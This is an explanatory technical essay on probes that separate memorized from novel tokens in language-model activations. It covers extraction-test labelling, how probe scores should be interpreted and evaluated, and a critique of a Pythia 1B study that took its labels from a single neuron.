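# Probes that tell memorized from novel tokens in a language model's activations

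## Memorized text, hidden activations and probes

A language model writes text one token, or small piece, at a time. It predicts some tokens because it has stored the passage they belong to, and others without having stored the passage. A memorization probe is a small classifier meant to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs.

After "Four score and seven years ago our", a model that has memorized the Gettysburg Address puts nearly all its probability on "fathers", then on "brought", and so on through the sentence. When the same model continues a speech in a similar style that it has not memorized, such as one with the line "At the end of your life, you will never regret", it still produces good English, but at most points several next words are plausible. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) compared these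 two passages in Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, by tracking one internal number from token to token. On a scale from −6 to 2, the number was below a dividing value of −1.3 for the Gettysburg Address and above it for the other speech.

The less famous speech may well have been in the training data too. Here, a memorized token is one the model predicts because it has stored the passage, and a novel token is one it predicts without having stored the passage, whether or not the passage was in its training data.

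Copyright is one reason to want such a probe. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging infringement by generative AI. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court held in November 2025 that memorizing song lyrics in a model is itself an act of reproduction. Privacy is another reason, since a model can leak personal details from its training data. A third is testing, since a model that recites benchmark answers scores higher than its abilities warrant.

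A model's confidence is usually measured by its loss, the negative log-probability it gives to the actual next token, which is near zero when the model is almost certain and right. Memorized tokens tend to have very low loss, but so does "much" after "Thank you very", which a model can predict without having stored any particular letter or speech. Slonski objects that loss-based detection therefore can't distinguish memorized text from common phrases and predictable patterns, which is a reason to look inside the model.

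### The numbers a probe works on

A token is a word or a piece of a word. One tokenizer might split "giraffe" into "gira" and "ffe", for instance. For each token the model keeps a vector, which is just a list of numbers (2,048 of them in Pythia 1B), and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a standard layer as a sum:

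stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and compresses the list back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is an MLP neuron. The number in Slonski's comparison was the value of neuron 6181 in layer 10. An activation is any of these internal values, whether it is the value of a single neuron or the whole residual stream at some layer.

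The activation at a token feeds the prediction of the *next* token, so a probe should use the vector at "our" to detect signs that the model is about to recite "fathers". The meaning of a single entry also depends on where in the model the activation is taken. Barez and colleagues point out that the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes it possible for one neuron to have its own meaning. In the residual stream, no operation singles out individual entries, so a property may be spread over all of them in some fixed proportion, which a probe tries to find.

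### Linear and two-layer probes

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If activations had only two numbers, a trained probe might have w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For h = (1.2, 0.3), the total is 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.6 and p is about 0.83, so the probe classifies the token as memorized. For h = (0.1, 0.9), the total is 0.2 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1.2 and p is about 0.23, so it classifies the token as novel. The border between the two classes is the straight line where the total equals zero.

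To find w and b, a researcher collects activations labeled as memorized or novel. The labels might come from an extraction test, which prompts the model with the start of a training passage and checks whether it reproduces the continuation. Training then adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty, which is −ln p for each memorized example and −ln(1 − p) for each novel one. If the labels in the example above are right, the penalties are about 0.18 and 0.26. The language model's own weights stay fixed during training.

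A straight border is sometimes not enough. Suppose memorized tokens have a value near 2 or near −2 in some activation, and novel tokens have a value near 0. No single cut-off on that value separates them. A two-layer probe first computes some intermediate values and passes them through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

p = sigmoid(v·ReLU(Uh + c) + b)

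Two intermediate values, ReLU(h − 1) and ReLU(−h − 1), are enough here. With a weight of 4 on each and b = −2, the probe outputs about 0.88 when h is 2 or −2 and about 0.12 when h is 0.

Researchers disagree about whether probes should be simple or complex, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews both sides. Some prefer simple probes because a complex one may work out the answer itself from features that the model never uses for that purpose. Others argue that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information an activation holds. The first concern seems more serious for memorization, because the aim is to find a signal that already exists in the model, and a large probe could construct its own.

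### Scoring tokens and scoring passages

Slonski's probe scores every token, but Slonski uses only the last token of each word, on the grounds that the model relies on different mechanisms to finish a word it has already started. For example, predicting "ffe" after "gira" requires knowing how to spell "giraffe" but doesn't require a memorized passage.

Other researchers want one score for a whole text. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, put each text into a template that ends by asking whether the statement is correct, and probe the activation at the last token. They hope this activation contains information about everything before it. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, fit probes to the activation at the final token and to the average of the activations across a passage.

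Averaging loses the location of the memorized part. If the two vectors from the linear example came from the same short passage, one from a memorized token and one from a novel token, their average would be (0.65, 0.6), which gives a total of 0.2 and a p of about 0.55. This is close to 0.5, although the probe's probability for each separate token clearly favored one label. A passage-level score can work for a text that is memorized throughout, but it is a poor way to find a recited sentence inside an otherwise original page.

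### Membership, ability to recite, and present recitation

People use the word "memorization" for several different questions. One is whether the text was in the training data, which is called membership and is what Liu and colleagues built their probe to detect. Another is whether the model can recite the text when given a suitable prompt. A third is whether the model is reciting at a given token in a particular run, and this is the question a probe for memorized tokens has to answer.

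Being trained on a text, memorizing it and reciting it are different things. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) stress in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that models do not memorize all their training data. A model may also encode a sequence that no prompt reliably brings out. A model that can recite the whole Gettysburg Address can also write an essay about Lincoln in which nearly every token is novel. Even a recited software license has a blank for the owner's name, which the model has to fill in from somewhere else.

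Word-for-word output also doesn't prove that a model is reciting from memory. A chat model asked to repeat a sentence will usually do so whether or not the sentence is familiar. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 training sequences and 3,000 comparable sequences from outside the training data, and it reproduced both groups at equal rates. The model was copying from the prompt, so its output didn't show what it had memorized.

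By definition, a token is memorized if the model predicts it *because* it stored the passage, which is hard to verify. The direct test is to train the model again without the passage and see whether the prediction changes. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this counterfactual memorization in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, and note that retraining once per example takes too much compute. Some researchers train a few models, each without a large block of the data. Most probe builders use a substitute that needs less compute, such as successful recitation or very high confidence, and the probe then learns whatever the substitute measures.

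### What a probe's score means

Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe classifies correctly at some cut-off, usually p = 0.5. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a random memorized example above a random novel one, so it needs no cut-off. For example, if three memorized tokens score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three novel tokens score 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1, the probe classifies five of the six correctly at a cut-off of 0.5, an accuracy of 83%. It scores the memorized token higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one memorized and one novel token, so the AUC is 0.89.

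Accuracy can be misleading when one class is rare. If one token in a hundred is memorized, a probe that always answers "novel" is 99% accurate but never finds a memorized token. AUC doesn't have this problem, because random scores give 0.5 whatever the mix of classes, as *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* explains. But a probe can have an excellent AUC and still be wrong about most of the tokens it flags as memorized. If 100 of 10,000 tokens are memorized, a probe that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 90 memorized tokens and 495 novel ones, so about 85% of the tokens it flags are novel.

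Even on balanced classes, a probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether this is high or low. The baseline could be always guessing the more common class, probing simpler representations such as fixed word vectors, or probing a model with random weights. Probing a random model works better than one might expect, because even random layers preserve a lot of information about the input words.

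A flexible classifier can learn nearly any difference between two sets of text. With 2,048 numbers per token, a linear probe can perfectly separate 2,049 examples under any labeling, barring special coincidences in their positions. Accuracy on the training examples can therefore be meaningless, and accuracy on new examples can mislead if they resemble the training examples too closely. Rupa and Andy found that a probe trained on one memorized text and one non-memorized text reached an accuracy of 1.000 on every model they tested, but the probe had learned to recognize the words.

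Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this flexibility. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe to predict random tags. They gave each word in the vocabulary one tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because the tags were random, a probe could succeed only by learning them word by word.

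| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe scored 97.3 on the real task, 0.1 points above the linear probe, but it did nearly as well on the nonsense task. Its score is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

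Rupa and Andy use a related test, the shuffled-label control. They shuffle the "memorized" and "not memorized" labels among the training examples, refit the probe and test it again, and the accuracy stays near 50%. This control is less demanding than Hewitt and Liang's. A probe can learn their random tags in training and reuse them in testing because the same words come back. Labels shuffled example by example give it nothing to reuse, so even a very flexible probe should end up near chance. The shuffled run does show how much luck can raise a score. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would give each passage one random label and test the probe on other tokens from the same passages. If the probe still succeeded, it would be recognizing passages, and the researcher would need to keep each passage entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

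If the memorized texts are all speeches and the others are all news, shuffling the labels also cannot reveal this, because it breaks their link to genre as well as to memorization. Slonski therefore paired each memorized sample with a matched control, a text of similar style and length that the model had not memorized.

Even on matched texts, a good score shows only that the information can be read from the activation. Later layers may not use it, as both Belinkov and Barez and colleagues warn. Testing whether they do requires an intervention, such as removing the probe's direction from the residual stream and checking whether the output changes. This test is necessary if the goal is to stop recitation rather than only flag it.

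## How extraction tests produce training labels

Researchers usually label a probe's training examples with an extraction test. In a common version, the researcher takes 64 consecutive tokens from the model's training data and splits them into a 32-token prefix and a 32-token suffix. The model receives the prefix and generates 32 tokens by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. The researcher labels the passage memorized only if all 32 tokens match the real suffix.

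For the Gettysburg Address, the prefix would be roughly the first sentence. The model would then have to reproduce the text from "Now we are engaged in a great civil war" to slightly past the end of the second sentence, including every comma.

A passage of n tokens is *(n, k)-memorized* if the model, given the first k tokens, greedily produces the remaining n − k. The test above checks for (64, 32)-memorization. The idea goes back to Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who extracted training text from GPT-2 in 2021. According to *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024), Carlini's group later used prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens with a 50-token suffix, while Pythia's developers set both lengths to 32.

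*A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) defines a suffix as memorized if each of its tokens is the model's top choice, given the prefix and the real suffix tokens before it. A researcher can check every position by running the model once over the real passage, and the same run produces the activations for the probe.

### From pass or fail to a probability

The greedy test ignores how confident the model is. Suppose every one of the 32 suffix tokens is the model's top choice, with a probability of 0.9. The passage passes. But most people use models with sampling, where the model picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. One sampled attempt then reproduces the whole suffix with probability

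0.9³² ≈ 0.034

or about 3.4% of the time. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.034)²⁰ ≈ 0.50

Hayes and colleagues turned this calculation into a definition. A passage is *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if n independent attempts produce the exact suffix at least once with probability p or higher. Here n counts attempts, whereas in (n, k)-memorization it counts tokens. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the condition is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p. The example passage meets it for n = 20 and p = 0.5, but needs 66 attempts for p = 0.9. Finding q requires no sampling, because it is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the real suffix tokens in one forward pass.

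The greedy test can also miss a passage that the model often reproduces. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B with a 50-token suffix. The model ranked the correct token first for each of the first 36 suffix tokens but second for the 37th, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and never returned to the original text. When sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model produced the whole suffix with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six attempts.

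In a test on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of Pythia's training data, 1.3% were extractable from Pythia 2.8B under the greedy test, while the probabilistic rate reached 9.04% with enough attempts. But if the researcher requires near-certain success (p = 0.999), the probabilistic rate stays below the greedy one until about 169 attempts. The greedy rate can therefore be higher or lower than the probabilistic one, depending on the number of attempts and the required chance of success. For training a probe, the extraction probability seems more useful than the greedy test's yes-or-no result, because a researcher can train on clear cases and leave out those with intermediate probabilities.

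### Passages that pass without being memorized

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) quotes Carlini's argument that extraction can be trusted because a model that outputs a sufficiently large and unique piece of training data must have stored it somewhere. But many passages that pass the test are fairly short or not very unique.

Cooper and colleagues measured the effect of suffix length. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, 50-token prefixes from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and 5,000 passages from articles dated after its training cutoff. With a 10-token suffix, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly, compared with 1.84% of the newer ones. Predictable text could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With a 50-token suffix, the rates were 0.74% and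 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out not to be new. The false-positive rate on Wikipedia for the usual 32-token suffix probably falls between the rates for 10 and 50 tokens.

Even a long suffix can be easy to predict from its prefix. For example, a model that has read "March 2016, April 2016, May 2016" can continue the list indefinitely. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, divide passages that pass the 32-token test into those the model guesses and those it recalls. They class a passage as guessed if it follows a template or if about half of its suffix is constrained by the prefix, judged by the overlap between the two. They describe the guessed share of extractable passages as significant.

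To check that the distinction between guessed and recalled passages corresponds to something inside the model, researchers trained small image-style classifiers on the attention weights of three Pythia models, which measure how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. The classifiers separated guessed, recalled and non-memorized passages well, with an F1 score of at least 89.0 for every class. F1 combines the share of passages assigned to a class that belong there with the share of that class the classifier finds. The lowest score for an older four-way division was 64.7, although four classes are also harder to tell apart than three. Guessed passages depended mostly on lower layers, where attention linked repeated pieces of text, and recalled ones on the highest layers. A probe trained on both kinds under the single label "memorized" could therefore identify many positives by detecting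 repetition.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found much the same in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* when they read passages that Pythia 6.9B seemed to have memorized despite seeing them very rarely. Of these, 54% were templates whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt, 21% were variants of other texts, 17% were repetitions or ordered lists, and 8% combined frequent patterns. Some were not memorized at all, since a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the passage could already complete it.

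In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. They used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and collected 151,598 sequences for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. The new model still completed up to 40% of the sequences when they deleted only exact copies, and about 1% when they deleted every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences.

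The 1% is closer to a true false-positive rate than the 40%. For every surviving sequence in the 40% that they looked up, Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates in the training data, such as a slightly reworded Declaration of Independence. Cooper and colleagues object that such sequences were never really absent from training. For the purposes of a probe this seems right, because a model that learned the Declaration from a slightly different copy is still reciting it. Most of the sequences left in the 1% were simple patterns such as price lists and Roman numerals.

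Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can memorize a passage that never appears intact in its training data. They fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 copies of a new text, with random tokens replacing some of the originals. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce the text when every second token in each copy was wrong. Labeling text as novel because the training data contains no exact match can therefore mislabel text the model reproduces from memory.

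### Memorized passages that fail

Lincoln's surviving manuscripts of the Gettysburg Address differ in their commas. A model that recites one version fails an exact-match test based on another, even though it has memorized the speech.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how much the exact test misses. They allowed up to five token edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) in a 50-token suffix, and counted a passage as extractable under sampling if the model produced an acceptable suffix at least once in a thousand attempts on average. Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable suffixes is impossible, since there are far too many, so they searched for the most probable ones and summed those. The results are therefore lower bounds. For OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages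 from its training data, the rates were:

| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test found less than a quarter as much memorization as the loosest one, while rates on Wikipedia text from after the training cutoff stayed close to zero. Many of the differences between the output and the reference text are trivial. In *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B wrote "money— that" where the reference copy had "money—that". That one space made the passage fail the standard test, even though its near-exact probability was 0.777.

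How much this harms a probe depends on where its negative examples come from. On Wikipedia, a random passage that fails the exact greedy test has only about a 2% chance of passing the loosest one, so few memorized passages end up among the negatives. Memorized passages are much more likely to end up there if the researcher takes negatives from the same famous book as the positives to match their style. For *Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, the published counts imply that roughly a fifth of the passages that fail the exact sampling test pass the near-exact one.

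An extraction test can also miss memorized passages if the prompt is too short, so a passage that fails after 32 tokens of context might pass after 200. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) found more memorized passages with longer prefixes, up to 400 tokens, particularly when the suffix was 50 tokens long (*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*).

A label based on a fixed window of tokens can also depend on where the window ends. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, use "probe" to mean any measurement of memorization, not a classifier on activations. They planted secret strings in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for text and images, then fine-tuned it on unrelated data and tested whether it could still reproduce them. One measurement was the average loss over the first 20 tokens of the target text, which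 left out the last four of the secret's 13 tokens. In one run, this average rose by only 0.0001, yet exact recall fell from 100% to 88% because the loss had jumped on the secret's final token, outside the window. In another, the average rose by 0.0150, but about 99% of the rise came from ordinary words before the secret, and the model still reproduced every string. These are small, hand-picked cases from one model, and the failures in the first involved only three of 20 strings.

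### Discounting what any good model could predict

Two proposals from 2026 try to separate memorization from predictability without retraining the model. Cooper and colleagues compare each passage with matched text that the model can't have memorized, such as newer Wikipedia articles for older ones. They compute the probability of the suffix for each of N matched controls and for the candidate passage, and then calculate

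p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

If four of 999 controls score as high as the candidate, the p-value is 0.005. A researcher who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% would label this candidate memorized. That rate holds only if an unmemorized candidate would be like another draw from the controls, so the controls must closely match the candidate. Hayes and colleagues, for example, checked their method by comparing Enron emails with emails from a 2007 spam collection, which differ in kind as well as in whether the model trained on them.

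Comparison with controls can change what counts as a high probability. In the Wikipedia experiment, a 10-token suffix needed a probability of more than 0.95 to stand out from the controls, while a 50-token suffix needed only about 0.000009. Controls can also show that a test doesn't measure memorization. One method optimizes a short prompt to make the model output a target sentence, and treats success as evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues used it to get a famous Wayne Gretzky quotation out of Llama 2 13B, then succeeded equally well with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

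One test counts a passage from a book as memorized if it scores above every passage in a newer book by the same author, after removing quotations from older works. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book is extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts. The threshold was a probability of about 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens, or an average of about 0.38 per token. This is far too high for text the model has never seen, so it is good evidence that the model retained some of the book. But a model sampling at such probabilities would repeatedly depart from the original text, so passages near the threshold make poor positive examples for a probe meant to detect recitation as it happens.

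Tiwari and colleagues need no control texts. They ask whether a suffix is likely after its own prefix in particular, or likely in general:

ratio = P(suffix | its own prefix) / average P(suffix | random prefix)

One extraction test divides a suffix's probability after its own prefix by its average probability, estimated with 5,000 random prefixes from the training data. A passage counts as memorized if both the suffix's probability after its own prefix and this ratio are high enough. The ratio helps exclude suffixes that are likely only because they are common, as may be the case when "John Doe" follows "The murder was committed by". In tests, "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" had a ratio of 3, whereas the ending of a line of game code about the "South Atlantic Sea Zone" had a ratio of 4,052.

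For the largest OPT and Llama models tested, 55% to 90% of supposedly memorized sequences failed this criterion. The failure rate was highest for suffixes that were four-token names, where one would expect the most false positives. More surprisingly, about 40% failed in a set of 50-token suffixes from a data-extraction contest, even though each sequence appears only once in the training data. In a small check with 50 names, the ratio correlated at 0.71 with the result of retraining a model without each passage.

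The ratio can wrongly count predictable text as memorized. A list of months, for example, gets a high ratio because it is very unlikely after a random prefix and nearly certain after the months before it. Random prefixes help identify text that is common everywhere, but not text that can be inferred from its own prefix, which is what Dentan and colleagues mean by guessing. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. Tiwari and colleagues set it to the average ratio for sequences known to be easy, which doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

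### From passage labels to token labels

All these methods label passages, but a probe for memorized tokens needs a label for each token. The simplest solution is to give every token in the suffix the label of its passage, which produces errors in both classes.

In the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the Dursleys are "proud to say that they were perfectly normal, thank you very much". A model needs to know the book to predict "thank", but only needs to know English to predict the "you" that follows. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by replacing activations from the start of the sentence with activations from random text, one position and layer at a time. The replacement could change the prediction of "thank", but "you" did not depend on the opening words. Across the passages they tested, the share of tokens that depended on the opening fell as the model recited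 more of the text. Many of the other tokens depended on nearby grammar, as a closing parenthesis depends on the opening one.

They also measured the problem by training two copies of Pythia 160M from the same saved version, one with new passages inserted into its data and one without. The first copy learned to recite the passages. The second correctly predicted about 25% of the roughly 2,000 recited tokens without ever having seen the passages. Some of the passages were scrambled text, which is nearly impossible to predict, so the share might well be higher for ordinary prose.

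Labeling errors limit what a probe's high accuracy can show. Suppose a researcher labels every recited token as memorized, a quarter of these labels are wrong, and all the labels in an equally large novel class are right. A perfect detector of memorized tokens would match only 75% of the labels in the first class and 100% in the second, for an accuracy of 87.5%. A probe with 95% accuracy on the same labels would have to be using other information, such as signs that the whole passage is famous.

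Errors in the novel class come from passages that narrowly fail the extraction test. In the Pythia 12B example, the model's top choice was correct for 49 of 50 suffix tokens, but the passage failed the greedy test. Giving each token the passage's label would mark all 50 as novel.

Labeling only the suffix is safer, because the test doesn't check whether the model can predict the prefix, and the first few words may not be enough to identify the passage. Each activation is used to predict the next token, so the first usable activation is the one at the last token of the prefix.

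Even accurate token labels might not match a clean division between memorized and novel tokens inside the model. Huang and colleagues copied activations from a model that had memorized the passages into one that had not. This could make the second model produce the next one or two recited tokens, but almost never four in a row. No single copied activation contained the passage, so a probe that reads one activation can at best detect a step in the recitation. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the second model used its own attention or MLP weights, which did not encode the passage. Recitation therefore seems to rely largely on the same mechanisms as ordinary text generation.

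Some probe builders don't use the extraction test. Slonski labels tokens by the value of a single neuron, and others label passages by the overlap between the model's output and the source text.

### Choosing the negative class

Most work on extraction concerns the positive label, "memorized", but a probe also needs examples labeled "novel", and those are harder to get right. Failing an extraction test is weak evidence that a passage is novel. Cooper and colleagues state that their comparison limits false positives but gives no information about false negatives, so it can't show that a passage is *not* memorized.

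The safest negatives are texts that were not in the model's training data, even as near-copies. A recent publication date isn't quite enough, because new books can quote old ones. Cooper and colleagues used *Sunrise on the Reaping* as the control for *The Hunger Games*, but had to remove its repeated quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The negatives should also match the positives in source, genre, format and length, and the model should process both in the same way. If it generates the memorized texts but only receives the others as input, the probe may learn to detect generation instead of memorization. A perfect match isn't always possible. The Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, can't be matched with newly written ones by Arthur Conan Doyle.

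The negatives also have to include text that the model predicts confidently. Otherwise a probe can succeed by measuring confidence, which the loss already measures. Good examples are the newer Wikipedia passages that OLMo completed exactly with a 10-token suffix, about 90 of the 5,000. OLMo predicted these suffixes confidently and correctly, and except where a passage contained older text, it can't have been reciting the article. Tokens like "you" after "thank" are useful for the same reason. They also come from the memorized passages, so a probe can't use a passage's genre or fame to tell them from memorized tokens.

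## Pythia 1B: labels taken from one neuron

In December 2024, Slonski tried to label individual tokens in Pythia 1B as memorized or novel without an extraction test. This was an early result on a small model. Slonski first labeled a small set of texts by hand and used them to find a neuron whose value separates the two kinds of token. He then used such a neuron to label a much larger set of texts, and trained probes on those labels.

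### Finding the neuron

The small set had 100 memorized texts and a matched control for each. Slonski took at most 100 tokens from each text, using only the last token of each word, for a total of 10,000. The samples labeled as not memorized also included repeated text, factual recall and simple patterns. Pythia predicts many of those tokens confidently, so a neuron that only tracked confidence would be poor at separating them from memorized tokens.

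Slonski ranked the neurons by Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two class averages divided by the typical spread within a class. For classes of equal size,

d = (m₁ − m₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2)

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's value on memorized tokens, and m₀ and s₀ are the same quantities for novel tokens. Suppose a neuron averages −3 on memorized tokens and 0 on novel ones, with a standard deviation of 0.65 in both classes. Then d is about −4.6, and if the values follow bell curves, a cut-off at −1.5 classifies about 99% of tokens correctly. For bell curves of equal spread, the accuracy of the best cut-off is Φ(|d|/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A d of 0.8, which is large by the usual convention, gives an accuracy of only 66%.

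The best neuron in layer 10 separated the two classes with 99% accuracy. But Slonski chose it because it separated these texts, so the figure is partly a result of the choice. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) calls this circular analysis, or double dipping, where a researcher uses the same data to decide what to test and to run the test.

Luck is not a plausible explanation for the 99% accuracy. Pythia 1B has 16 layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, or about 131,000 neurons to choose from. Even if each neuron had the same value on every token of a text, leaving only about 200 independent observations, and none had anything to do with memorization, the best of them would by chance reach a d of only about 0.64, or an accuracy of about 63%. The more serious problem is that a search this wide will also find neurons that respond to any consistent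 difference between the two groups of texts. For example, famous speeches tend to be older than obscure ones.

Cohen's d compares only averages, so it can also miss a neuron whose values on memorized tokens fall both above and below its values on novel ones. This case calls for a two-layer probe.

### Two million labels

For the larger set, Slonski used MLP neuron 1857 in layer 10, a different neuron from the one in the Gettysburg Address comparison. Slonski ran Pythia on SlimPajama text and labeled tokens by this neuron's value, requiring runs of at least 10 tokens. This gave a million tokens in each class. Requiring runs helps because a neuron's value can cross the cut-off on a single token for many reasons.

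Cerebras made SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens, by removing duplicates and low-quality text from the larger RedPajama (Cerebras, *SlimPajama*, 2023). Pythia learned from a different collection, the Pile. The Pile and SlimPajama overlap in their sources, but Pythia may not have seen a given passage from SlimPajama. The neuron's label also doesn't require Pythia to reproduce the passage.

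Removing duplicates makes text such as software licenses rarer in the sample, but Pythia can still recite a license when only one copy remains. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found that most of what the Pythia models memorize occurs at least six times in their training data. The ordinary prose in this repeated material was largely website boilerplate, religious texts, and licenses or other legal language. A million memorized tokens found by any method will probably contain a lot of this material, which looks quite different from a random web page.

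A single neuron's activation can also depend on the specific word. Slonski found that neuron 5422 in layer 11 separates memorized from novel tokens, but that its values for the word "the" form a third cluster. Other neurons behave similarly for "an", "to" and "for". Neuron 5422 didn't supply the labels, but its behavior shows how using one cut-off for all words could mislabel the most common ones.

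### What 99.9% measures

Slonski trained linear and two-layer probes on the output of each layer, and they reached 99.9% accuracy. Accuracy was already very high at layer 3.

The test tokens came from the same collection as the training tokens and were labeled by the same neuron, so the 99.9% measures how closely a probe matches neuron 1857's labels. If the neuron mislabeled 1% of tokens, a probe that reproduced its labels exactly would score 100% on this test but classify 99% of tokens correctly, and a probe that corrected the neuron's errors would score lower.

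Copying a neuron is also easy, because an MLP neuron is almost a linear probe already. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write out the standard calculation. Before the nonlinear function, a neuron's value is

w·x + β

where x is the residual stream after normalization, a step that rescales the vector to a standard size. This has the same form as the total inside a linear probe. Slonski seems to have read the neurons at this point, because the scale in the Gettysburg comparison went down to −6, while the usual nonlinear function, GELU, never outputs less than about −0.17. A linear probe on the residual stream just before layer 10 could therefore come close to perfect agreement by learning the neuron's own weights. The shuffled-label control wouldn't reveal this.

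The accuracy at layer 3 is more interesting because neuron 1857 is computed seven layers later, so the residual stream must already contain something that predicts its value. Slonski points out that this could be the kind of text, since the memorized tokens come from particular kinds, such as books, speeches, licenses and disclaimers, while the others come from randomly selected text. A probe could do well by recognizing legal language, for example.

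Some of Slonski's other measurements suggest that this happens in the early layers. On novel speeches, the probe's average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 53.9 at layer 0, 32.3 at layer 3 and 0.2 at layer 9. On memorized speeches it was 64.2, 79.9 and 99.8. Both groups belong to the same genre, and their averages differ by only about 10 points at layer 0, compared with almost 100 at layer 9. Average scores aren't accuracies, but these suggest that the large test set makes the early layers look better at detecting memorization than they are.

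Adding "Here is a passage from the Bible" before a novel speech raised the score at layer 0 from 53.9 to 85.9. With the same sentence added, the score at layer 9 was only 8.7. The early probe responds strongly to a hint that famous text is coming, but the hint has little effect on the later probe when the speech that follows is unfamiliar. This is good evidence that the late layers contain information beyond genre.

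### The test on matched texts

Because the classes were unequal, Slonski also tested the two-layer probe on a curated set, where memorized and novel samples came from the same kinds of text. Accuracy stayed near 100%. This is much better evidence than the result on the large set, because a probe that only recognized licenses or speeches would fail on the curated set.

The curated set appears to be the same as, or at least overlap with, the set Slonski used to find the neuron. Although the probe never trained on these texts, its training labels came from a neuron that Slonski had picked for its performance on this kind of material. If the neuron responds to some difference other than memorization between the famous texts and their controls, the probe will have learned to respond to it too, which will raise its score on the curated set. A new set of memorized texts, with new controls, would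 be a better test. Rupa and Andy later tested probes on held-out memorized passages, including on Pythia 1B, and found a signal well above their shuffled-label control.

The curated set also has fewer independent examples than its 10,000 tokens suggest, because they come from only about 200 texts. Counting each token as an independent example is a mistake that Makin and Orban de Xivry call inflating the units of analysis. If a probe labels one token of the Gettysburg Address as memorized, it will probably label the next one the same way, so 100 tokens from the speech provide much less evidence than 100 tokens from 100 different speeches.

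If a probe made no errors on 10,000 independent tokens, a researcher could be 95% confident that its true error rate was below about 0.03%. If it made no errors on 100 independent texts, the researcher could only be 95% confident that the rate was below about 3%, because a probe that fails on 3% of texts still has about a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right. A probe with near-perfect accuracy on this set could therefore still fail on about one in 40 memorized texts.

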